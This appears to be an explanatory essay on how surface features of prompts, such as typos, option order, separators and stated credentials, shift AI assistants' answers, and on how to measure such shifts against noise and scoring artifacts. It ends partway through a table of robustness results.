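# Do surface features of a prompt show that AI assistants only follow cues?

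## Two readings of a helpful answer, and what counts as a surface feature

AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude base their answers on what a person asks, but also, sometimes heavily, on how the person writes, such as the layout, the spelling, the order of a list, a "please", or a remark about the writer's job. Some people take this as evidence that assistants respond to cues in the text and don't keep track of what users need, while others think it shows much less.

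Take a patient's message to a clinic. It describes a complaint, the patient's medication and an earlier diagnosis. A second copy gives the same clinical facts with a few typing errors and some stray blank space. A team at MIT led by Abinitha Gourabathina produced altered copies of thousands of patient notes and put them to four language models, GPT-4 among them, with questions such as whether the patient should manage the problem at home. MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported that the models recommended self-management 7 to 9 percent more often under all nine kinds of alteration. So for some patients the advice changed although the medicine had not. (Several of the nine went further than typing errors. The team also removed gender markers and added slang or dramatic expressions, and this colourful language had the largest effect.)

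The *need* behind a request is what would actually serve the user, whether or not the request states it. A *surface feature* is a property of how a request is presented, such as layout, tone, option order or a self-description. A *shift* is a change in the answer, or in the distribution of answers, when a surface feature changes and the need does not.

Some pairs of messages look like the clinic pair but differ in more than surface features. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical cases to discuss, most of them with a chatbot. Two participants with the same case, a bleed around the brain, sent what the researchers call "very similar messages" and got opposite advice. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The Star printed both messages in *Health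 advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Both mention a stiff neck and pain from light. One user describes a terrible headache, while the other also says that it came on suddenly and is the worst ever. GPT-4o's reply to the second user cites the sudden onset and the severity as possible signs of meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

Bean told the press that "very, very small words make very big differences", but some small words should. The advice to rest was still dangerously wrong, but the pair does not isolate a surface feature. Both users were working from the same case and so had the same need, but one message contained better evidence of it. An assistant has only the message to go on, so any definition of an irrelevant feature has to refer to what the request reveals about the need, and this is harder to specify than it first seems.

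### What training rewards

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers run a very large body of writing through it, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample replies and then on ratings. People compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Automated raters, such as a second model with a list of criteria or a program that checks whether code runs, also do much of the rating. This training makes replies like the preferred ones more probable.

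No step in this procedure gives the model direct access to the user's need. Raters supply approval, and they usually never had the problem described in the request. Their approval often correlates with meeting the need, or assistants would be useless, but it also correlates with other things.

Researchers have worked out how trained systems come to rely on those other things, though in simpler programs than assistants. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a program that predicts from a product review's text how many readers will vote it helpful. Suppose book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers also give more votes. Cheerful reviews will then tend to get more votes, though not because they are cheerful, and the program will learn to predict more votes for them. Data collection can have the same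 effect. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, genre will seem to predict the score.

An assistant could learn cues in the same way, with raters' approval in place of the votes. For example, if raters liked long answers, it could learn to give longer ones. Veitch and colleagues did not study assistants, so extending their findings from review classifiers is an inference, but the mechanism requires only a training signal and a feature that happens to correlate with it.

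Training could also produce a model that works out what the person wants. People express the same need in many ways, and the same wording can serve different needs, so over millions of varied requests such a model should get better ratings than one that only stores cues and responses. Text prediction also favors such a model, because knowing who is writing, and why, helps to predict what comes next. There is some evidence that models carry this kind of information. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reviews experiments with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal activity. In one experiment, researchers had a Llama 2 chat model write conversations with users of stated identities, and probes then recovered the users' age, gender and ethnicity with high accuracy. The researchers described a "user model"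 inside the system. However, information about a user's age is very different from information about what the user needs, and a successful probe shows that the information is present without showing that the answer depends on it.

How assistants are built is thus compatible with either outcome. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) finds two kinds of argument inconclusive. The first infers from a model's causal history that it has no mental states. The second, called the robustness strategy, holds that if a system fails when a task is changed slightly, we should be less confident that it has the ability its successes suggested.

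### The two readings and what each predicts

On the *cue-following reading*, a helpful assistant has learned to respond to cues that went with approved answers in training, without tracking what the user needs. Someone who holds this view can accept that the answers are usually good, and that the cues may be very numerous and combine in subtle ways. But they deny that anything in the assistant's processing between the prompt and the answer represents the user's need.

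On the *need-tracking reading*, the assistant forms some estimate of what the user needs, and this estimate guides its answer. This is a claim about function, so it doesn't require the assistant to be conscious or to care. The estimate may be poor, and other things may also influence the answer.

Suppose an experimenter changes a prompt's surface features but not the user's need. If the assistant follows cues, its answer should change whenever the altered feature went with different approved answers in training. If it tracks needs, its answer should stay the same, apart from random variation and honest misjudgement. Now suppose the experimenter changes the need and leaves the surface features nearly the same. For example, in a long question about whether it is safe to take ibuprofen, the experimenter replaces an antacid with a blood thinner in the user's list of medicines. The tone, layout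 and length stay the same, but the right answer is very different. An assistant that follows cues should change its answer too little or not at all, while one that tracks needs should change its answer to fit the new need.

These predictions don't cleanly separate the two readings. A defender of cue-following can always reply that "blood thinner" is itself a cue that appeared with warnings in training, and for a well-known combination of drugs the reply is fair. The need-changing test is more informative for combinations that training is unlikely to have covered. The cue-following reading, for its part, predicts that answers will shift with features that have been associated with approval, and it is hard to see how using a semicolon in place of a comma could be one of them. If such a change alters the answers, brittleness may be a better description than cue-following, and a system that tracks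 needs can be brittle too.

### When a feature tells nothing about the need

A surface feature is *need-irrelevant* when it tells us nothing more about the need once the rest of the request is known:

P(need | request, feature) = P(need | request)

Here "request" means the rest of the message and the earlier conversation. The left side is the probability of each possible need given the request and the feature, and the right side is its probability given the request alone.

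Let V(a, n) be the value of answer *a* to a user with need *n*. An assistant that makes the best use of the evidence picks the answer with the highest expected value, which is the sum over all needs of P(n | request, feature) × V(a, n). If the feature is need-irrelevant, it drops out of the sum, and the best answer is the same with or without it. Changing the answer because of such a feature is therefore a mistake, though it may be a small one. If the feature is evidence about the user's need, the sum changes, and keeping the same answer may be a mistake.

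This definition concerns users and their requests. Veitch and colleagues give a matching definition for the system. They write Z for the information that should not affect a prediction and X(z) for the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except in cases of probability zero. An assistant usually draws its answer at random from a range of possible ones, so the natural version for assistants compares the two distributions of answers. Counterfactual invariance defines what an assistant must do to ignore a feature, and need-irrelevance determines when it is fair to require this. Veitch and colleagues deliberately leave open when to require invariance, writing that each analyst must judge whether a dependence counts as "spurious" for the use in hand. Need-irrelevance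 gives the analyst a specific condition to assess when making that judgement.

Their analysis also contains a warning for anyone who edits prompts. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful, so enthusiasm can affect the vote legitimately as well as by accident. Similarly, a real nurse would probably have written a different message, with the drug's generic name and the route of administration. An experimenter who inserts "I am a nurse" into a layperson's message therefore tests only the effect of that sentence.

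The two kinds of experiment have names in software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software using only its inputs and outputs. In an *invariance test*, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output, such as adding a typing error or changing a place name in a complaint to an airline. In a *directional test*, the change should move the output in a known direction. For instance, adding "You are lame" to the complaint should not make a program rate its mood as more positive. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which applies these tests to models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt, points out that they check the relation between two outputs, not whether either is correct.

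One pair of CheckList results shows why a tester cannot tell from an edit's type whether it should change the answer. The task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. Changing a person's name in both questions should not affect the verdict, but changing it in only one should make the questions different. BERT, a language model of that period, failed in 11.8% of cases when the name changed in both questions and in 35.1% when it changed in one, so it did worse when the edit should have affected its answer. A program that always gives the same answer would pass every invariance test, which checks that the answer stays the same after an edit, so good results on those tests alone are weak evidence of need-tracking.

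### A question about a medicine

A worked case makes the condition concrete; the numbers are invented. A user asks an assistant about a medicine. Judging by the rest of the message, the probability that the need is clinical, meaning that the user will give the drug to patients, is 0.10. The message then turns out to include the sentence "I am a nurse". Suppose that 50% of users with a clinical need say this and 2% of the others do. By Bayes' rule,

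P(clinical | "I am a nurse") = (0.50 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) = 0.050 / 0.068 ≈ 0.74

The sentence is 25 times as common among clinical users, and this turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 25 to 9. Now suppose that the user has listed three other medicines and puts them in a different order. Clinical and other users are equally likely to choose either order, the odds stay at 1 to 9, and the probability stays at 0.10. Reordering the list is need-irrelevant and the credential is not. (Silence is weak evidence too. If the assistant takes into account that a user has *not* claimed to be a nurse, 0.10 falls to about 0.05.)

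The result depends on how many non-clinical users also say the sentence. If people learn that it gets them fuller answers, and 10% of non-clinical users start to say it, the probability after reading it is only 0.36. The result also depends on the rest of the request. If the probability were already 0.90, for example because the message asked about an infusion rate on a named ward, the same sentence would raise it to above 0.99, and the best answer would change little.

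Even a relevant feature is relevant to only part of the answer. If the assistant estimates a clinical need at 0.74, it has good reason to discuss adjustments for kidney function and to skip explaining what a milligram is. The level of detail may therefore change with the credential, but the correct maximum dose should stay the same for the same drug, form and patient. If the two replies give different maximum doses, at least one is wrong, whatever the estimated need. So the condition has to be applied to each part of the answer separately.

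Kearney and colleagues tested models on questions whose right answer should not depend on who asks. A doctor confirmed that, for each symptom in the medical questions, the user's demographics did not affect whether to seek medical attention. The researchers then placed real conversations from 1,396 people before the questions and compared the answers. Llama 3 70B answered Black and White users differently on a little under half of the medical questions. The researchers had picked the questions on which each model was least certain, so the share on ordinary questions is presumably lower.

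The wording of a question can have the same split effect. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same trial abstracts and asked either whether a treatment works or whether it does not work. The negative wording may reveal a doubt that a good answer would address, but it cannot change what the trials found. The two wordings led to the same conclusion about the evidence in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when an identical question was asked twice, so most of the disagreement would have occurred without any change in wording.

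### Which features are irrelevant, and how often

Five kinds of surface feature recur in the experiments on assistants, and they differ a great deal in how often they meet the condition.

The order of options is nearly always a surface feature. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that an AI shopping agent chose the first-listed option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the other cues carried little weight. Nothing about the buyer explains that preference. Order does carry information when the user says that the list is a ranking, or when a shop puts the best match at the top. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) removed the shop's ranking by shuffling eight products at random on a mock shopping page, so position carried no information about them. Even then, an agent trained on well-sorted pages might favour the top of the list because better matches appeared there in training.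 On a shuffled page this is still an error, but a milder one than disregarding the buyer.

Separators and similar formatting belong in the same class. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between the examples in a prompt, such as a comma or a new line. Scores for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, varied by as much as 23% either way. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar of prompt formats to guarantee that the differences they tested were irrelevant. The grammar treats two formats as equivalent only if they share the same structure and labels. Equivalent formats can therefore differ only in spacing, punctuation, capitals and numbering style, and few other surface features allow such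 a strict guarantee of irrelevance.

Politeness is usually irrelevant, since a "please" doesn't change which dose is safe or which line of code contains the bug. Tone more broadly is less clear-cut, because it can convey urgency or fear. In the MIT experiment, the uncertain wording represented patients with health anxiety. Such a patient may well need a more reassuring reply but the same decision about whether to come in.

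Cues about length are often relevant to how long an answer should be. A user who writes "briefly" comes close to saying outright that they want a short answer, and a one-line question typed in haste is weaker evidence of the same wish. Neither cue is a reason to make the answer less accurate.

Of the five features, credentials and other self-descriptions vary the most in relevance from one question to another. "I am a nurse" raised the probability of a clinical need from 0.10 to 0.74 in a question about a medicine, but it would be irrelevant in a question about the last train to Leeds.

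## How to measure a shift without mistaking noise or scoring for sensitivity

To test whether a need-irrelevant feature changes an assistant's answers, an experimenter writes versions of each request that differ only in that feature and checks that they mean the same thing. The experimenter then runs each version many times, scores the answers, subtracts the changes that would have happened anyway, and reports the rest for individual items (questions or tasks in the test set) and on average. Mistakes at most of these steps make assistants look more sensitive than they are, but a few hide real shifts.

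### Versions that keep the meaning

A program can shuffle options or swap separators without changing the wording. Paraphrases are riskier because experimenters usually have a language model write them, and the model may add or lose content. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a patient describes a "somewhat intense ache" in the arms after sneezing. GPT-5.2's long paraphrase adds that it is "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which the patient never said. If an assistant gives different advice after reading this, it may be responding to the new clinical information. In that case, counting the changed answer as an effect of wording exaggerates the assistant's sensitivity.

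Checking carefully that paraphrases keep the same meaning takes several stages. For *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and threw out those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model tested whether each version logically followed from the other. Finally, people compared about 1,250 pairs, with 92 to 98% agreement depending on the dataset.

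Even a few percent of faulty pairs would matter when the effect is only a few points. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, paraphrasing lowered average accuracy by 3 to 6 points for each of the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested. Random variation would have raised some scores and lowered others. The models may instead have memorised the original wording, or some paraphrases may have garbled the problem. For most models, taking the majority answer over all versions of a problem recovered most of the loss. This could mean that each problem had a few bad paraphrases, or that the models occasionally fail on unfamiliar wording.

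### Running each version many times

Assistants usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the answer changes between two versions of a prompt, and the *noise floor* is the flip rate between two runs of the same prompt. Anyone who runs each version only once will count this randomness as an effect of the feature and overstate sensitivity.

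The noise floor varies a lot between models and tasks, so an experimenter has to measure it for the model and task being tested. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two runs of 14 models differed in 5.37% of cases overall, but Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32. The floor was 23.8% for the questions Yun and colleagues asked about trial abstracts.

Many experimenters reduce noise by setting the model's *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 tasks ten times each at temperature zero. In each task the model had to call a software tool with the right arguments. Depending on the model, only 0.7 to 2.7% of the tasks changed between pass and fail across the ten runs.

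A run at temperature zero yields one answer and doesn't show how close the model was to giving another, so it can exaggerate a shift or miss it. If a model is split 51 to 49 between two answers, a stray comma can reverse its choice while barely changing the probabilities. If a rude tone lowers the probability of the right answer from 95% to 60%, the experimenter will see no change, but users who get randomly drawn answers will see many more errors.

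Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works out how much repetition helps. Let A be the score on item x in run ε. Its variance has two parts:

Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A])

Some of the variance in a measured shift arises because some items are harder than others, and some because the model answers the same item differently from run to run. Averaging over K independent runs divides the run-to-run variance by K but doesn't change the variance from item difficulty. The experimenter reduces that by giving both versions of the prompt the same items, so that a hard item lowers both scores.

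Wang's example compares two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. With one run each and no pairing by item, a difference would have to be about 11 points to be statistically significant, but pairing and averaging would lower that threshold to 2 to 4 points. The same arithmetic applies to two versions of a prompt, so a small unpaired experiment can easily miss a real shift.

### Scoring the answers

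Scoring can introduce much larger errors than randomness does. Many multiple-choice tests use *log-likelihood scoring*, in which the model never writes an answer. A program reads the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable option as its choice. Suppose a prompt asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option B". The model may give a bare "B" very little probability as its opening word, and the ranking of four tiny probabilities may be a poor guide to what it would have written. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", a bare letter becomes a natural next word and the score rises, although the written answer might have been the same under both prompts.

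Log-likelihood scores also depend on how the options are phrased. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), allowing alternative phrasings of only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points.

Some programs score written answers by rigid matching, which looks for a set form of words. Others count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference is "50 years". A prompt's format can easily change how a model phrases an answer without changing the answer itself, so both methods tend to make models look more sensitive to format than they are.

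Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much of the apparent sensitivity comes from scoring. They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, or standard test sets. Three were multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the graduate-level GPQA Diamond). The other three required written answers to questions about novels and film scripts (NarrativeQA), competition math problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

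The researchers used 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, and GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested reply format, but did not change the question. The models answered at the equivalent of temperature zero.

The study compared two ways of scoring. The older automatic methods were log-likelihood for the multiple-choice tests, word overlap for NarrativeQA, and, for MATH, a program that extracts the final expression and recognises equivalent forms. SimpleQA had no such method. The alternative used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference.

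Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, but it fell to 0.5 when the judge scored the answers. So nearly all of the apparent sensitivity came from log-likelihood scoring.

Hua and colleagues also tested whether different templates rank the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average correlation over all pairs of templates. The last column shows how often all 12 templates led to the same verdict when people graded the answers.

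| Benchmark | Rank correlation, automatic scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations in the first three rows cover only the four open models, because the researchers could not apply log-likelihood scoring to the others. (For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59.) With all seven models, the judge's correlation for GPQA rises from 0.50 to 0.90. But models of very different ability can easily keep the same ranking even if their answers change, so the higher correlation is weak evidence that the answers are stable.

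The MATH row suggests that an experimenter doesn't need a language model as judge, provided the scoring program can recognise a right answer in any form. Recent progress can't explain the findings either, because the standard deviation across prompts for Llama 2 7B, a much older model, fell from 14 points to 2 when the judge scored the answers.

Three students checked the judge by grading 3,600 answers, from Gemma 2 on the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1 mini on the rest. Their grades closely matched the judge's overall (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), though less so on NarrativeQA (0.67). On 73% of questions, the students graded the answers the same under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That seems too strong, since the choice of template affected whether the answer was right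 on the other 27% of questions (48% in GPQA).

The paper reports no reruns of identical prompts, so we don't know how much of that 27% is noise. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time it answered a question, its 12 verdicts would all match on only about 69% of questions, even if all 12 prompts were identical. This isn't an estimate of the noise, because real models' answers vary on some questions and hardly at all on others, and vary less at temperature zero. But it shows that 27% is compatible with quite small differences between any two templates.

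These results are a good reason to distrust large format effects from older multiple-choice experiments with log-likelihood scoring. They provide little evidence about open-ended help, because every question had a reference answer and the judge only had to decide whether the reply matched it. For GPQA, the judge was instructed to ignore explanations. A reply that left out a warning or talked down to the user would get the same mark as a better reply with the same answer. The templates also varied the instructions around test questions and included almost nothing about users' moods, credentials or circumstances.

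Two earlier papers looked at open-ended requests, though with models from 2024 or before. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rewrote such requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The models were steady on simple requests but less so on complex ones, especially coding and creative tasks. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the template had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrasing did on open-ended ones. A model's stability on an exam may therefore be a poor predictor of its stability in conversation.

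Open-ended replies also make the judge's task harder. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini preferred the same response under two equivalent sets of judging instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 7 of 10. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), agreement between judge prompts with nearly the same meaning ranged from 0.0 to 0.7 on the kappa scale. An inconsistent judge adds flips of its own, so the noise floor has to come from rerun answers scored by the same judge in the same way.

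### Subtracting the noise floor

In an invented example, an experimenter tests 1,000 items with two possible answers each. Running the identical prompt twice changes the answer on 60 items, so the noise floor is 6%. Reordering the options changes the answer on 90 items, a flip rate of 9%. That is only 3 percentage points above the noise floor, so reporting the raw 9% would overstate the effect threefold.

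If we treat the two rates as independent, the standard error of the excess is about 1.2 points, so chance alone would rarely produce an excess this large. With only 200 items, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, and the same excess would be very weak evidence of sensitivity.

An excess of 3 points doesn't imply that reordering reversed exactly 30 answers. Let p be the probability of one of the two answers under the first version and q its probability under the second. For independent runs,

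flip rate between versions = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average noise floor of the two versions = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

excess = (p − q)²

The excess is therefore the squared change in probability, averaged over items. An excess of 3 points could mean that 3% of items reversed completely, or that the probability moved by 50 points on 12% of items. Because squaring shrinks small changes, this measure can make a widespread but mild shift look negligible. If the probability moved by 10 points on every item, the excess would be only 1 point.

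A shift larger than the noise floor shows that the edit changed some answers, but the feature of interest may not be the cause, because any edit might have had the same effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it did so in 14.1%, a difference well within chance. In their re-analysis of MedPerturb, a set of altered patient cases, 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded the noise floor did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

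Their baseline paraphrases changed about as much text as the edit under test, where possible. This matters because more editing produces more flips. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text altered by the paraphrase rose from 5% to up to 60%. If the baseline paraphrase is too light, the feature will look more powerful than it is. If the paraphrase changes the meaning, it will produce legitimate flips that may hide a real effect of the feature, whereas in a simple test of paraphrases those flips would inflate sensitivity.

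Comparing a feature's effect with that of paraphrases also helps distinguish cue-following from brittleness. If the feature shifts answers no more than arbitrary rewording does, the result is not specific evidence that the assistant follows that cue.

### Averages, single items and extremes

The simplest measure is the change in mean accuracy. If p_i and q_i are the probabilities of a correct answer to item i before and after an edit, it is the average of q_i − p_i over all items. Its sign shows whether the edit helped or hurt, but gains and losses cancel. If an edit changes ten of 100 answers from right to wrong and another ten from wrong to right, mean accuracy stays the same, while the flip rate is at least 20%.

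A model's overall score can stay the same while its grades on individual questions change. Faghih and colleagues graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model Qwen3 1.7B scored the same on the original questions as on the majority verdict over all wordings, but the two grades differed on 23.1% of questions. Some of this may be noise, since their experiment had no reruns. Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect of the same kind with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its accuracy stayed between 80 and 82% under four rewordings, but their published standard deviations imply that 2.7 to 4.4% of results changed between any two. Based on their reruns, the noise floor was no more than 1.5%.

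The flip rate counts changes that cancel out in the average, but it doesn't show whether answers got better or worse, so an experimenter should report losses and gains separately. It also depends on what counts as a change. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that measures based on accuracy don't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. Comparing only the most probable answer to each version of the prompt misses any shift in probability that leaves that answer the same.

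Jensen-Shannon divergence registers such changes. Let P and Q be the distributions of answers under the two versions, and M = ½(P + Q) their average. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum over answers k of P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)]. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, "yes" stays on top, but the divergence is about 0.02. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, this measure detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

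Some developers also don't release their models' probabilities, and the probability of the next word means little for a long free-form reply. An experimenter can instead draw many replies, sort them into categories such as "stay at home" and "see a doctor", and compare the counts between versions of the prompt. Two small samples will differ by chance even if the prompt had no effect, so the divergence between the counts needs a noise floor too. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers for each version, pooled the 20, and reshuffled them into two groups 10,000 times to see how large a divergence chance alone would produce. Like the flip rate, the divergence doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

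The *spread* is the gap in score between the best and the worst of several equivalent prompts. It measures how much an unlucky choice of format could lower the score, and FormatSpread, the tool from Sclar and colleagues, estimates it. *Brittlebench* (2026) instead separates the variance due to task difficulty from the variance due to the prompt. Because the spread uses only the highest and lowest scores, which are partly due to luck, noise always increases its expected value.

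In another invented example, ten formats do not differ at all, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, as it would for a model with 80% accuracy on 400 questions. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is about 3.08 standard deviations, so the expected spread is about 6 points although the true spread is zero. With two formats it would be about 2.3 points, and with 100 it would be about 10. Testing more formats therefore makes a model look more sensitive even if none of them matters.

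The errors are fully independent only if each format gets its own questions. If all ten share the same questions, a hard set lowers every score together and doesn't widen the spread. Only variation from run to run then inflates the spread, so the inflation is smaller, and more runs reduce it further. An experimenter can also pick the best and worst formats on one half of the items and measure the gap between them on the other half. If the formats do not really differ, the second gap will average zero.

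## Formatting, spelling and the order of options

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, could vary by up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats, such as one with the label "Passage" and one with "PASSAGE". The prompts were *few-shot*, meaning each contained one or more solved examples, in the same format, before the question.

The search tool FormatSpread looks for the best and worst formats without running every format on every question. It treats this as a *bandit problem*, like that of a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines without wasting coins on the others. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over that format's true accuracy. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates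 that format's distribution with the results. Formats that do well therefore get more tests. The program uses half of its tests to look for the best format and the other half to look for the worst in the same way. With GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats cost less than $10 per task on average.

The 76 points are an extreme value. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5 the median was 6.4 and the maximum 56. Even gaps of ordinary size could change which model looked better. When LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse their order by at least as much. However, the main results relied on log-likelihood scoring, which can create format effects by itself. (The spreads were even larger when the model's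 output had to begin with the expected answer, but that is also a rigid way to score.)

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, kept the format fixed and reordered the options. GPT-4 scored 84.3% on a set of common-sense questions in the original order. With the least favourable orders it would have scored 71.7%, and with the most favourable 94.6%. On abstract algebra the range was 27% to 80%. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, varied more, with a gap of about 74 points between the least and most favourable orders on a set of logic puzzles.

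No user would see gaps like these, because the researchers chose the orders knowing the right answers. The gap roughly measures how many questions some reordering can turn from right to wrong. A single reordering has a much smaller effect on average accuracy. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options once lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 2 to 3%.

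Zheng and colleagues studied the same problem in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the option letters. A model may give "A" a higher probability than "D" regardless of the text beside each letter. Zheng and colleagues proposed a method called PriDe to correct for this preference.

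An invented example shows how such a correction can work. Suppose we put the same options in many different orders and average the probability the model gives each letter, so that the content cancels out. The averages are 40% for A and 20% each for B, C and D. On a new question, the model gives 45% to A, 40% to B, 10% to C and 5% to D, so its raw choice is A. Dividing each figure by the letter's average and rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 29% for A and 52% for B, so the corrected choice is B. If the model had given B 90% on the new question, the correction would not have changed its choice.

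### Results from 2025 and 2026

Su and colleagues tried 30 symbols as the separator between solved examples. On MMLU, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst symbols was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. For GPT-4o it was 45.63 points, from 78.59% with "@" to 32.97% with "?".

The GPT-4o figure depends heavily on one symbol, "?". The model's average over all 30 symbols was 69.30%, with a standard deviation of 8.80 points, so its score with "?" is more than four standard deviations below the mean. These numbers imply that "?" alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and that without it the standard deviation would be just under 6 points. A question mark is also an odd separator, since many questions already end with one.

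Part of the problem may be that the models failed to detect where one example ended and the next began. Qwen2.5 7B scored 14.2 points higher on MMLU when Su and colleagues named the separator in the prompt. In a dictionary look-up task, they found that good separators coincided with more *attention* to the key words in the examples. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how strongly each piece of text influences the processing of the others. This experiment is weak evidence about how assistants respond to ordinary chat messages, because those don't contain a series of examples.

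*Brittlebench*, a test suite from Meta, comes closer to ordinary use. Its main results involve no solved examples, and the models write out their answers. It covers six multiple-choice benchmarks and four kinds of edit:

- garbled words, including typos, missing small words such as "of", stray spaces, and split or merged words
- padding, which means five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt
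- added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote.

The table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful edit of each kind. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Model | Score on unaltered questions (%) | Garbled words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
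| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

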